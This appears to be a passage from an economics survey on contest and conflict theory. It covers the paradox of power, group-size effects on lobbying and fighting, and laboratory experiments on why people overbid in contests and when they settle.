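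In another version of the model, each side can keep part of its butter safe from the other. This lowers the threshold and reduces arming, but it preserves more of the original inequality. If half of each side's butter is secure and resources are 140 and 60, each side makes 25 guns, and their incomes are 95 and 55. The ratio between the two sides falls from 2.33 in resources to 1.73 in income. With no secure butter, it would fall to 1.

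The paradox can disappear when the sides fight over something neither of them produced. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, considers two nations that contest an outside resource and can spend no more than they own. It finds that equally skilled nations make equal gains if the poorer one owns at least a quarter of the value of the prize. If both own less than that, both spend everything. With a prize of 100 and resources of 20 and 10, for example, they end with 66.7 and 33.3, so the richer nation is still twice as rich. The notes also point out that the equal gains follow almost directly from the assumption that fighting skill does not depend on wealth. A rich state that can buy better weapons or training would keep more of its advantage.

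Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the side with more resources is more likely to win if the players dislike risk or if their inputs complement each other in production.

The outcome also depends on decisiveness, r. At r = 1 a poorer side can still compete with fewer guns, but at a high r even a small deficit in guns greatly reduces its share of income. With resources of 140 and 60 and r = 4, the poorer side puts all 60 into guns, the richer side makes 75, and their incomes are 18.8 and 46.1 respectively. The income ratio is 2.45, slightly above the resource ratio of 2.33. At r = 2 the income ratio would be only 1.22.

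*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the theory in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects and found support for the paradox of power. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) says that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. It also uses the paradox to explain why politics redistributes income from rich to poor. I find the laboratory evidence more convincing about incentives than about actual wars or politics, where wealth may also buy skill, allies and influence over the rules.

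### Conflict that destroys part of the prize

Fighting often destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. If two firms contest an outside prize of 100 and the fight destroys 30 percent of it, they compete for 70 and spend 17.5 each instead of 25. Their combined loss still rises from 50 to 65, because they lose 30 of the prize on top of the 35 they spend.

In the guns-and-butter model, destroying a fixed fraction of the butter does not change how much each side arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that destruction lowers the value of captured butter and of the butter a side gives up to make guns by the same proportion. With combined resources of 200, each side still makes 50 guns. If war destroys 30 percent of the remaining 100 units of butter, each side expects 35 units.

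Once both sides have armed, each would rather divide the butter peacefully and receive 50. But the prospect of a settlement does not reduce arming if guns determine the division. Other bargaining rules do reduce it. If each side receives what it would have expected from war plus half of the butter that peace saves, guns influence only part of the division, so each side makes 41.2 guns and ends with 58.8 butter.

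Settlement may not be better if the sides choose war or peace before they arm. Chang and Luo, in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, assume that more weapons cause more damage. Sides that expect to fight therefore arm less than sides that expect to bargain, because each gun they add destroys part of the prize. For example, suppose war destroys 0.02 times the sum of the squares of the two sides' guns. Each side makes 27.4 guns, and together they produce 145 units of butter, of which war destroys 30. Each expects 57.5 units, compared with 50 from an armed settlement. They can expect more from war only because they committed to it before arming. Once each side has its 27.4 guns, both could do better by cancelling the war and sharing the 145 units.

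Chang and Luo also describe a 2014 experiment by Smith and colleagues, which varied the cost of weapons and whether destruction grew with arms. Conflict was most common when weapons were cheap and destruction did not depend on them, and least common when weapons were cheap and destruction grew with arms. Destruction that grew with arms therefore discouraged fighting in the experiment, although in theory it can make war more attractive than an armed peace.

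Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that a rich side may want war even when the poor side does not. They assume that the winner keeps a larger share of its own butter than of the butter it seizes. For example, if the sides have resources of 140 and 60, and war destroys half of the loser's butter and none of the winner's, the richer side makes 46.7 guns and the poorer side 37.9. The poorer side has less reason to arm because most of what it could win is the richer side's butter, half of which would be destroyed. The richer side expects 57.6 from war and the poorer side 30.8, whereas an armed settlement would give each 50.

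The poorer side may then gain by giving resources away. If it transfers 25.7 of its 60 units to the richer side before either chooses war or peace, it will put everything it has left into guns in either case. It will have no butter for war to destroy, so the richer side no longer gains by fighting. If war causes even slight general destruction, the richer side prefers to settle. The poorer side then ends with 48.5, more than the 30.8 it expected from war, although the gift made the initial distribution more unequal.

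## How do individuals respond when the rival is a group?

When the members of a group pay individually and all benefit from a win, the group's total spending responds to its rival's spending just as a single player's would. Each member also cuts its own spending by one unit for every unit a teammate adds. Both results assume that every unit of spending costs the same. If each additional unit costs more than the last, members cut back by less and larger groups gain an advantage.

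### Two totals to respond to

Suppose two groups of firms lobby a ministry over a technical standard. If the ministry adopts Group A's standard, every firm in A gains V, and the firms in B gain nothing. A win is a public good within the group, because one firm's gain doesn't reduce another's, and each firm gains V whether or not it spent anything. Each group's chance of winning is its share of total spending.

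If a firm spends x, its teammates spend T and the rival group spends Y, the firm's expected payoff is

V(x + T)/(x + T + Y) − x.

An extra unit raises the group's chance by the same amount whichever firm pays for it. The firm therefore wants its group's total to equal √(VY) − Y, the best response of an individual with the same stake, and its own best outlay is

x = √(VY) − Y − T,

or zero if its teammates already spend enough. Suppose V is 100, the rival group spends 4 and the firm's teammates spend 10. The firm wants a group total of 16, so it spends 6. If a teammate adds 2, the firm cuts its outlay to 4. If the rival group goes from 4 to 6.25 instead, the firm wants a total of 18.75 and raises its outlay to 8.75.

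Free-riding makes it hard for a group to coordinate its response. After that increase, the group needs to add 2.75 in total. If each of four firms adds 2.75 because it expects the others not to change their spending, the total rises by 11. If each relies on the others to add it, the total doesn't rise.

In equilibrium each group spends 25, whatever its size, so a lone firm with 100 at stake has an even chance against a group of eight. The lone firm's expected payoff is 25. If the eight firms split their group's spending equally, each pays about 3.1 and has an expected payoff of 46.9. The model doesn't determine how they split it, since any division that adds up to 25 is an equilibrium.

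Unequal stakes within a group determine which members spend. If one firm has 100 at stake and its teammates have 60 each, the first firm spends the whole 25. At that level, another unit of spending is worth 1 to that firm but only 0.6 to each teammate.

### Rising marginal costs

Group members often find each additional unit of effort harder to supply than the last. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) give two reasons. A person who gives many hours to a campaign has fewer left for everything else, and a person who cannot borrow freely must give up increasingly valuable uses of money to contribute more. They expect both effects to be stronger among the poor, who have less access to credit and more often contribute time.

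They measure the effect by the elasticity of marginal cost, α, which is the percentage rise in the cost of the next unit when a member's effort rises by 1 percent. Constant costs mean α = 0, and a cost that grows with the square of effort means α = 1. In their model, when teammates add one unit of effort, a member cuts its own by

1/(1 + αS/(2e)),

where e is the member's effort and S is the total effort of both groups. At α = 0 the cut is one for one. At α = 1, with two equal groups of four, it is only 0.2.

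The next table compares a group of eight with a group of two when a win is worth 100 to every member. In the last two rows, effort e costs e²/2.

| | Group's effort | Effort per member | Group's total cost | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost, 8 members | 25 | 3.1 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Constant cost, 2 members | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Rising cost, 8 members | 13.3 | 1.7 | 11.1 | 0.67 |
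| Rising cost, 2 members | 6.7 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 0.33 |

When each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the larger group puts in more effort in total but less per member. It can spread the work so that nobody has to supply the later, more costly units. Both groups bear the same total cost in this case, but the larger group gets more effort for it and so wins more often.

Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, analysed groups of different sizes competing for a public good, first assuming equal wealth and no risk aversion, then without these assumptions. The larger group spends at least as much in total, although each member spends less, and it wins at least as often. Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1995), in *A General Model of Rent Seeking for Public Goods*, let members value private consumption too, so they must give up some of it to lobby. They find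 that a group's spending grows with its size and wealth, and that free-riding is less than one for one. When either group gains members, the two groups' combined effort rises, except in extremely lopsided contests.

Rising costs also weaken a favourite's response to its rival. In the example, when the pair raises its effort slightly, the group of eight adds about 0.29 units for each unit the pair adds. With constant costs, a favourite with the same two-thirds chance of winning would add 0.5. At α = 1, a group's response becomes excessive, meaning that it adds more effort than its rival added, only when its chance of winning is above about 0.81, compared with 0.75 at constant cost.

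### Olson's thesis and the divided prize

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Esteban and Ray, who quote this passage, call the claim the group-size paradox and trace a similar argument to Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto expected that if a tariff cost each of a thousand people one franc and brought one person a thousand francs, that person would lobby hard and the thousand would resist weakly.

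Olson's claim is correct if costs are constant and the winners must divide the prize. Suppose the winning group splits a prize of 100 equally, so each member has 12.5 at stake in the group of eight and 50 in the pair. The groups behave like two individuals with those stakes, so the eight spend 2 in total, the pair spends 8, and the pair wins 80 percent of the time.

Many prizes are partly divisible and partly not. A region that wins autonomy may gain both mineral revenue, which its people must share, and self-government, which they all enjoy in full. Esteban and Ray work out when a larger group does worse in such cases. Let θ be the fraction of a member's benefit that comes from the public part, so that 1 − θ comes from the divided part. A small increase in a group's size lowers its chance of winning if

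α < 1 − θ

and raises it if α is greater than 1 − θ.

To see why, suppose a group grows by 1 percent and its total effort stays the same. Each member's benefit from winning falls by (1 − θ) percent because more people share the divided part of the prize. Each member also supplies 1 percent less effort, which lowers the cost of their next unit of effort by α percent. If that cost falls by more than the benefit, members want to supply more than this reduced amount, and the group's total effort rises.

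For example, suppose a win brings every member a public benefit of 20 and gives the group another 80 to divide. Winning is then worth 30 to each member of the group of eight and 60 to each member of the pair. The next table gives the larger group's chance of winning for this prize and for the two extremes.

| Prize | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to divide | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
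| 20 for each member and 80 to divide | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 100 for each member | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Although the mixed prize gives an even chance at α = 0.5, a group's strength falls as it grows from two members to four and rises after that. This happens because the divided part is two thirds of the benefit in a group of two, one half in a group of four and one third in a group of eight. Against the pair, a group of four would have a 49 percent chance and a group of 32 would have 57 percent. Whenever the prize has some public part and marginal costs rise, a growing group eventually gains from adding members.

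If α is above 1, a larger group wins more often even when the whole prize is divisible, but its members may still be worse off. At α = 2, the group of eight wins 61 percent of the time, but each member's expected payoff is 7.5, compared with 17.3 for each member of the pair. Esteban and Ray prove that a member's expected payoff always falls with group size when the prize is wholly divisible and always rises with it when the prize is wholly public.

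Esteban and Ray support their case with informal observations. Rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be a mistake if small groups were stronger. Lobbies for pensions and subsidies usually appeal to broad categories instead of splitting into tiny ones to avoid sharing. These observations fit the model, but they don't measure α, and the dispute over divisible prizes depends on whether α is above or below 1. Esteban and Ray expect Olson's pattern to be more common among rich groups that contribute money, for example in campaigns for tax cuts or tariffs.

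### Rewards inside the group

A group can also reduce free-riding by giving more of the prize to members who contributed more. Olson called such rewards selective incentives. In *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, Nitzan and Ueda (2010) let each group's leader decide how much of the prize's divisible part to distribute by effort, with the rest shared equally. Rival groups cannot observe this choice.

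Distributing the whole prize by effort would give members too strong an incentive, because they would compete with each other for shares as well as against the rival group. If the prize is money and members value each unit equally, the best fraction to distribute by effort is one minus the group's chance of winning. A group with a 30 percent chance should distribute 70 percent by effort, and its rival should distribute 30 percent. Nitzan and Ueda find that the larger group always wins more often when groups choose their rules this way and part of the prize is public. This requires that the group can observe its members' efforts and that its leader keeps to the announced rule.

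All these models add up the members' efforts. But a legal campaign may need lawyers, expert witnesses and local organisers, each of whom makes the others more useful. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group size, collective action and complementarities in efforts*, show that a larger group can do better if this complementarity is strong enough relative to how far members must divide the prize. *Group size and group success in conflicts* adds another factor, returns to scale, which is whether doubling every member's effort more than doubles the group's impact or less than doubles it.

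### When members act together

Free-riding is a problem for the group but not necessarily for everyone in the contest. Suppose again that costs are constant and that two groups of four compete for a win worth 100 to each member. If a group's members choose their spending together, they count the gains of all four, so the group behaves like one player with a stake of 400. The expected payoffs of each member of A and of B are:

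| | B's members act separately | B's members act together |
|---|---|---|
| A's members act separately | 43.75 and 43.75 | 16 and 64 |
| A's members act together | 64 and 16 | 25 and 25 |

Each group does better if its members act together, whatever the other group does. But if both groups do this, their combined spending rises from 50 to 200, and all eight members end up worse off than if everyone had acted separately.

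How a group responds to outsiders also depends on whether its members cooperate. If A's members act together and B's do not, A spends 64 and B spends 16, the same amounts that single firms with stakes of 400 and 100 would spend, and A responds excessively to B's spending. If A's members acted separately, A would spend 25 and barely react to B's spending.

### Groups in the laboratory

In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups spend the same as individuals. They varied whether the rivals were individuals or groups, and whether group members could punish each other.

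If all subjects maximise their own earnings, none of this should affect spending. With a win worth 100 to each member, each side should spend 25 in every version. The option to punish should not matter because a selfish subject has no reason to pay to punish a teammate once the spending is over. Teammates can predict this and ignore the threat.

Individuals spent more than predicted, and groups spent substantially more than individuals. The excess was therefore largest in groups, where free-riding should in theory reduce each member's spending. Groups spent even more when members could punish each other, so the threat of punishment evidently had some effect.

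Pressure on free-riders can make the whole group better off in an ordinary public-goods problem, but in a contest much of the extra spending it produces only offsets the other group's extra spending. In the example with groups of four, a group gains by pressuring its free-riders only if its rival does not do the same.

The experiment alone does not show why people contributed so much. Subjects might have cared about their teammates' earnings, enjoyed winning as a team or misjudged their chances. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) therefore ran a second experiment that measured both how subjects behaved in a conflict and how willing they were to help others at their own expense. They measured this willingness with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by refusing to cooperate. They concluded that parochial altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group, explained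 the conflicts, and that their design ruled out the competing explanations.

Belonging to a group may also make people more willing to start a contest. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) let two parties fight over resources or take an outside option, and kept the expected monetary gain from fighting the same in every version of the experiment. Subjects chose conflict more often when they would fight as part of a group than when they would fight alone. The effect was strongest when two players faced one, and in groups whose membership depended on the players' own choices. Ke and colleagues attribute the results to a non-monetary satisfaction from fighting in a group, which is a different motive from concern for teammates' earnings.

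Large groups free-ride less in the laboratory than Olson's argument implies. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports public-goods experiments without rival groups, in which groups of up to 100 subjects contributed in much the same way as small groups, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. In contests between groups, members of larger groups tend to spend further above the Nash prediction than members of smaller groups do, so the disadvantage of size often does not appear.

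### Favouritism and spite

Concern for teammates and hostility to outsiders have the same effect on spending as a larger stake. Suppose both groups have n members and a win is worth V to each. If every player puts a weight a on each teammate's payoff and a weight −s on each outsider's, each behaves as though its own stake were

V(1 + a(n − 1) + sn).

In equilibrium each group spends a quarter of this amount. With four members, V = 100 and no spite, an altruism weight of 0.2 raises the group's spending from 25 to 40. A weight of 1, which means members care as much about teammates as about themselves, raises it to 100, the same as when members act together.

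Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, ask which of these attitudes would survive selection on relative payoff, the process that leads individuals to overspend in one-on-one contests. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when an experimenter forms the groups at random, so family ties or shared interests alone cannot explain this favouritism.

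A member who spends more helps itself and hurts its n rivals, both of which improve its relative position. But it also helps its n − 1 teammates, who receive the benefit without paying, and that worsens its relative position. Together, these effects raise the stake that matters for selection from V to 2nV/(2n − 1). The evolutionarily stable outlay is therefore V/(2(2n − 1)) for each player. Attitudes lead players to choose this outlay if

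a(n − 1) + sn = 1/(2n − 1).

Altruism and spite are substitutes in this equation. For V = 100, it gives these results:

| Members of each group | Nash total per group | Stable total per group | Altruism needed without spite | Spite needed without altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 25 | 28.6 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Very many | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

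Players in the model cannot see each other's attitudes, so an altruist gains nothing from a reputation for kindness. The argument also does not rely on relatedness or on the survival of whole groups. Konrad and Morath note that it would still hold if the players formed new groups after every contest.

In the model, favouritism and spite can survive together, but either alone can also produce the stable outlay. The model fits the laboratory results poorly. In it, selection leads individuals to spend 50 and groups of four to spend 28.6, whereas Abbink and colleagues found that groups spent more than individuals. The order could reverse if people acquired their attitudes in very small groups and carried them into larger ones. If the members of two groups of four had the altruism weight of 0.33 that is stable in pairs, each group would spend 50, while two such people competing alone, with no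 teammates to care about, would spend 25 each. Konrad and Morath do not make that assumption, and in their model favouritism and spite are weaker in larger groups.

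## Do people and organisations escalate as the models predict?

In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium predicts, and they adjust less than they should when their rivals' spending changes. Underdogs tend to spend less against stronger rivals, as the models predict, but the evidence that favourites escalate is weaker. Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see what contestants spend, although visible lobbying spending looks small compared with the rents at stake.

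### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, students sit at computers in groups of two to four. Each round, every student receives an endowment of experimental money and decides how much to spend trying to win a prize. The computer draws the winner as in a lottery contest. Students keep what they did not spend, the winner also gets the prize, and the experimenter later converts earnings into cash.

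Most experiments last for many rounds. Many experimenters form new groups after each round so subjects cannot build up an understanding with a rival or take revenge. Others keep the same groups throughout, which gives subjects a chance to learn to collude.

In one experiment by the economist Roman Sheremeta, four subjects, each with an endowment of 120, competed for a prize of 120 in each of 30 rounds. In the Nash equilibrium, each player spends 22.5 and can expect to gain 7.5. The subjects spent 34.1 on average, so they lost about 4 each per round.

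Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, compared 30 studies of this kind. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the Nash prediction, and the median excess was 72 percent. The largest excess, 256 percent, comes from an experiment by Anderson and Stafford in which five subjects competed once for $5. They spent $2.85 on average, compared with a Nash prediction of $0.80. At the other extreme, subjects in a study by Schmidt and colleagues spent 30 percent less than predicted. Subjects in a 1991 study by Shogren and Baik came close to the prediction, spending 1 percent more.

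Subjects overbid more when their endowments were larger relative to the prize and when they faced more rivals. These two factors, together with whether groups stayed the same, account for 45 percent of the variation between studies. For two players with new rivals each round and an endowment equal to the prize, Sheremeta's estimates imply overbidding of only about 22 percent.

Subjects usually spend less as they gain experience, but still more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, note that this gap does not shrink in some contests with many battles, such as the tug-of-war. They also report that subjects often do not overbid in two-player all-pay auctions or in tournaments where performance is effort plus a random error.

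### When overbidding becomes overdissipation

In Nash equilibrium, n equal players together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Their total spending exceeds the prize only if they overbid the equilibrium by more than 1/(n − 1), which is 100 percent for two players, 33 percent for four and 12.5 percent for nine.

The term "over-dissipation" can hide the difference. In the first lottery-contest experiment, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, two subjects competed for $8 and spent $2.24 each instead of the predicted $2. Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, calls this over-dissipation of 12 percent, but the two subjects together spent an amount equal to only 56 percent of the prize.

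The average outlays in Sheremeta's 2013 survey, which covers 39 versions of the contest across the 30 studies, show how often the total exceeded the prize:

| Players | Versions of the contest | Nash total as a share of the prize | Versions in which the average total exceeded the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 67% | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 75% | 11 |
| 5, 9 or 10 | 3 | 80% to 90% | 3 |

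In two-player contests, players almost always spend more than the models predict, but their combined spending rarely exceeds the value of the prize. In the three exceptions, it did so by less than 3 percent. Larger groups usually spend more in total than the prize is worth. In Anderson and Stafford's experiment, five subjects spent a total of $14.25 competing for a $5 prize.

In *Policy making and rent-dissipation*, Bullock and Rutström (2007) concluded from earlier work that experiments with a fixed prize generally do not show overdissipation. Most studies available at the time had two players, and many of the four-player experiments came later.

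Their own experiment tested a case in which selfish, rational players should overdissipate. Two subjects had $10 each and chose how much to spend on lobbying, up to $6. Whoever lobbied harder received a transfer from the other, and the transfer grew with the difference in their influence. In equilibrium each spends $4, their efforts cancel out, and both end up with $6. Neither can safely stop lobbying, because a subject who spent nothing while the other spent $4 would be left with $1.20. Subjects did overdissipate, both when their lobbying was equally effective and when it was not.

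### Do subjects follow the response curve?

The curve peaks at a quarter of the prize, and spending more than that is never the best response, whatever rivals spend. Average spending was above that level in 37 of the 39 versions in Sheremeta's survey, so wrong guesses about rivals alone cannot explain the overbidding.

In a contest between two equal players, a subject who misjudges the rival's spending should always spend less than the Nash outlay, because the best-response curve peaks at the equilibrium. Sheremeta makes the stronger claim that this holds in general, but in a four-player contest for 100, a subject who expects the rivals to spend 25 in total instead of 56.25 should spend 25 instead of 18.75. Mistaken beliefs could therefore explain some overbidding in larger groups, but not outlays above a quarter of the prize.

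Changing the number of players also tests the models, because more rivals usually spend more in total. Lim, Matros and Turocy had groups of two, four and nine compete for a prize of 1,000. The last column of the table is the best response to what the rivals spent on average.

| Players | Nash outlay | Observed outlay | Rivals' total | Best response to that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 325 | 245 |
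| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 906 | 46 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 2,608 | 0 |

Subjects spent about the same amount however many rivals they had. In the groups of nine, the rivals' total was more than two and a half times the prize, so a subject who wanted to earn money should have spent nothing. The best responses are approximate because rivals' spending varied from round to round, but the variation was too small to justify spending 326.

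These comparisons do not show what the subjects expected. In *Escalation in conflict games*, Konrad and Morath (2019) asked 422 subjects before each contest how much they thought their rival would spend. Two subjects competed for a prize of 450, but there was only a one in three chance that either would receive it. If neither did, they moved on to another contest with new rivals, for up to five stages. Each subject played this game 15 times. In some sessions, subjects could earn a bonus for accurate guesses.

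A contest with a one in three chance of paying out 450 is equivalent to a lottery contest for 150. The best response should therefore peak at 37.5, when the rival also spends 37.5. In the version without an option to leave, Konrad and Morath estimate that a subject's outlay rises by 0.26 for each unit of expected rival spending, minus 0.001 times the square of that spending. The estimated outlay therefore rises and then falls, as predicted, but it peaks at a much higher level of expected rival spending, between about 87 and 260 after allowing for rounding in the published figures.

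For example, if a subject expects the rival to spend 80 instead of 40, the best response falls by about 8, but the estimate implies that the subject spends between 3 and 8 more. Subjects seem to spend more against a rival they expect to spend heavily, when they should be cutting back.

This estimate does not cleanly measure how people respond, because a subject's expectations also depend on their own attitudes. People who were keen to win and spent a lot also tended to expect others to spend a lot. Konrad and Morath were studying how spending changed over the stages, not the shape of the curve, and included the beliefs as a control.

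Subjects also respond to events that should not matter. Several experiments have found that those who win one round spend more in the next, even though the rounds are separate and luck helped decide the winner. Sheremeta compares this to gamblers' belief in a "hot hand".

None of these experiments tests whether people raise their spending by more than a rival does. In most of them, rivals spend far more than a sixteenth of the prize, a range in which the model predicts no such response. Konrad and Morath's estimated slope is never above 0.26, but a single smooth curve fitted to all subjects could easily miss a steep section where the rival's spending is near zero. In a direct test, subjects could compete for a prize of 100 against a computer that announces its outlay in advance. The experimenter would raise that outlay from 1 to 4 and see whether subjects raise theirs by more than 3.

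### Do underdogs retreat and favourites escalate?

Inequality between contestants usually lowers total spending in the laboratory, mostly because the weaker side spends less. Chowdhury and colleagues cite three experiments, including March and Sahm's, in which the discouragement effect was stronger for weaker players. They also describe a tournament among schoolchildren in which giving disadvantaged children extra training improved overall performance.

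However, the averages can hide opposite reactions. According to Bullock and Rutström, Schotter and Weigelt found in 1992 that some disadvantaged subjects dropped out of a tournament while others spent too much. In Bullock and Rutström's unequal game, where one subject's lobbying was much less effective, the disadvantaged subjects spent more than predicted. Theory suggests that, if subjects could choose any amount, the disadvantaged side should have spent about $0.40 and the stronger side $3.24. Dropping out would not have protected the disadvantaged subjects, since the stronger side could still take their money.

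Konrad and Morath's subjects all had the same money at stake, but some cared more about winning than others. Konrad and Morath classed those who spent more than average in the first five games as strong types and the rest, about 60 percent, as weak types. As the subjects met new rivals, they could learn that most people were not very aggressive. Under the hump-shaped response, this should encourage weak types to spend more and allow strong types to spend less.

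Weak types did spend more, by about 1.5 units per stage. The increase was largest in groups with many weak types, and absent in groups with many strong ones. Strong types cut their spending by about 2.2 units per stage in the earlier games, but this effect was of borderline statistical significance and disappeared in later games. Konrad and Morath warn that subjects may also have been learning about the game or about their own preferences.

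This is better evidence for the underdog's response than for the favourite's. March and Sahm's stronger subjects did not relax against a weak opponent, but that does not show that they would escalate if the opponent spent more. Earlier experiments in which favourites moved first and spent heavily do not show this either, because they concern commitment.

### Joy of winning

Subjects may overbid because they enjoy winning as well as the money. Sheremeta tested this after the 30 rounds of the four-player contest by asking the same subjects to bid for a prize of zero. They had to pay their bids and could gain only the knowledge that they had won. More than 40 percent spent something, and those who did tended to spend more in the contests for money as well, with a correlation of 0.31.

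If joy of winning adds a fixed amount to the prize, that amount would have to be about 62 to explain why these subjects spent 34.1 on a prize of 120. The results of Lim and colleagues are harder to explain this way. With a prize of 1,000, the joy of winning would have to be worth 300 in groups of two, 611 in groups of four and 2,301 in groups of nine. People may enjoy beating eight rivals more than beating one, but it seems implausible that the enjoyment is worth more than twice the prize.

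The zero-prize test has other weaknesses. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, point out that subjects who make mistakes when the prize is positive may also make them when it is zero. Subjects may also feel they ought to bid because the experimenter has asked them to.

### Relative payoffs and spite

Other subjects may want to earn more than their rivals. Mago and colleagues estimated this motive alongside joy of winning in an experiment with four-player groups. They classified 67 percent of subjects as status-seekers, who gave up some of their earnings to get ahead of others. Subjects spent less when they could see photographs of their rivals, perhaps because they felt closer to them.

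In another experiment, Balafoutas and colleagues measured subjects' attitudes to other people's earnings, then had them compete at a task. Spiteful subjects worked harder, but so did those who disliked inequality. Herrmann and Orzen (2008) likewise note in *The appearance of homo rivalis* that concerns about fairness could in theory produce the overbidding seen in earlier experiments. Overbidding alone is therefore not evidence of spite.

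Subjects overbid less when they played against computers whose choices they knew beforehand. This suggests that rivalry matters, since subjects had no reason to envy a computer's earnings, but they may also have overbid less because knowing the computer's choice made the best bid easier to work out.

This motive also cannot explain all the overbidding. In a lottery contest, players who care only about relative payoffs should together spend exactly the value of the prize. That fits the two-player experiments in which total spending was close to the value of the prize, but most groups of four spent more. Their members would have to value a rival's loss more than an equal gain of their own, or have some other reason to overbid.

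### Mistakes

Mistakes tend to raise average spending because subjects have more room to overspend than to underspend. With four players and a prize of 100, each player spends 18.75 in the Nash equilibrium, but a confused subject who chose at random between 0 and 100 would spend 50 on average.

To test this, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 under two different spending limits, keeping everything else the same. Both limits allowed the Nash equilibrium outlay of 22.5 per person.

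| Maximum outlay | Nash outlay | Average if subjects chose at random | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22.5 | 30 | 29.3 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 20 | 21.0 |

Subjects spent less when the limit was lower, and even slightly less than the Nash prediction, which was the same under both limits. This is the clearest evidence that subjects make mistakes, although Sheremeta cautions that the higher limit came with a larger endowment, which may have made subjects more willing to spend.

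Mistakes also cost little and are hard to notice. If a subject in a four-player contest for 100 spends twice the Nash outlay while the others follow the prediction, their expected payoff falls only from 6.25 to 2.5. In any one round they see only whether they won 100 or nothing, which tells them little about whether they are spending too much.

Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy therefore ran contests in which subjects received a share of the prize in proportion to their outlays instead of a chance of winning all of it. The equilibrium is the same, but subjects can see directly what each outlay earns. Their spending was closer to the prediction, varied less and moved towards the equilibrium over time. Making extra spending increasingly expensive strengthened the effect. But sharing the prize also meant that nobody was the sole winner, so the change does not separate the effect of mistakes from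 that of joy of winning.

Shogren and Baik's 1991 experiment supports the same conclusion. Subjects spent an average of 8.11, close to the Nash outlay of 8. Sheremeta attributes this lack of overbidding to the low maximum outlay of 24, but random choices under that limit would have averaged 12. The full information Shogren and Baik gave subjects about expected payoffs may be a better explanation.

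When two people had to agree on a single bid, they spent 25 percent less than individuals did and earned more. This suggests that organisations in which several people review a budget may overbid less than individuals. Spending was higher in Abbink and colleagues' group contests, but there each member chose and paid separately.

Sheremeta (2018), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, tested the main explanations on the same subjects in an eight-part experiment. Sheremeta found significant support for all the existing theories, but impulsive behaviour was the most important factor.

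### Misjudged probabilities

People often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In a contest with many players, each has a small chance of winning and may overestimate what another unit of spending would achieve. Sheremeta illustrates this with a standard weighting formula, which raises each player's equilibrium spending from about 6 percent of the prize to 7 percent when there are 15 players, but lowers it from 25 percent to 13 percent when there are two.

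Applied to other group sizes, the same formula predicts overbidding only with 12 or more players. It predicts spending 43 percent below the Nash outlay with four players and 14 percent below it with nine. Almost all of the experiments had fewer than ten players, and in most of them subjects spent far more than the Nash outlay. Misjudged probabilities may still affect behaviour in combination with joy of winning, as some researchers have found, but they cannot be the main cause of overbidding in small groups.

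Overconfidence runs into a similar problem, because in Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model it lowers spending between two players, who usually overbid in the laboratory.

### Selection through beliefs

Spending can also rise during a conflict because the less aggressive contestants leave. In one version of Konrad and Morath's experiment, subjects could choose to stop after the first stage and take 60 points. If only one member of a pair wanted to stop, a coin toss decided for both. In equilibrium, a subject who cared only about money could expect to earn about 90 points by continuing, so nobody should have stopped.

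Subjects chose to stop about half the time. Strong types were 15 to 24 percentage points less likely to stop, so they made up a larger share of the later stages, and average spending rose by 23 percent. Subjects whose first rival had spent more than they expected were also more likely to stop, even though they would face someone else in the next stage. They seem to have treated one aggressive rival as a sign that the others would be aggressive too.

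This offers an explanation of escalation other than the response curve. Much of the change in average spending came from who remained, but an observer who saw only the average would think that people had become more aggressive. This explanation cannot account for overbidding in experiments where nobody can leave, but it may matter in lawsuits and price wars, where the parties that find fighting least worthwhile can settle or withdraw.

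### When rivals settle instead

Subjects often avoid the contest if they can. In experiments by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, one subject could offer the other a payment to avoid a fight. Many pairs learned to use such payments even when the agreement was not binding. When payments were not possible, two subjects competing for a prize of 60 spent 29.3 each, which left each with an expected gain of 0.7. Sharing the prize equally would have given them 30 each.

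Other experiments let subjects toss a coin for the prize instead of fighting over it. They often did so, even when one was stronger than the other or when the loser of the toss could still choose to fight. In a study by Cason and colleagues, two contestants who could communicate usually colluded and spent close to nothing.

Dechenaux and colleagues describe a 2005 patent-race experiment by Silipo in which subjects could cooperate before or during the race. They cooperated often when they started level, but less often when one had a head start. If the prize was small, cooperation usually broke down near the finish. When pairs competed, the subject who was behind tended to give up.

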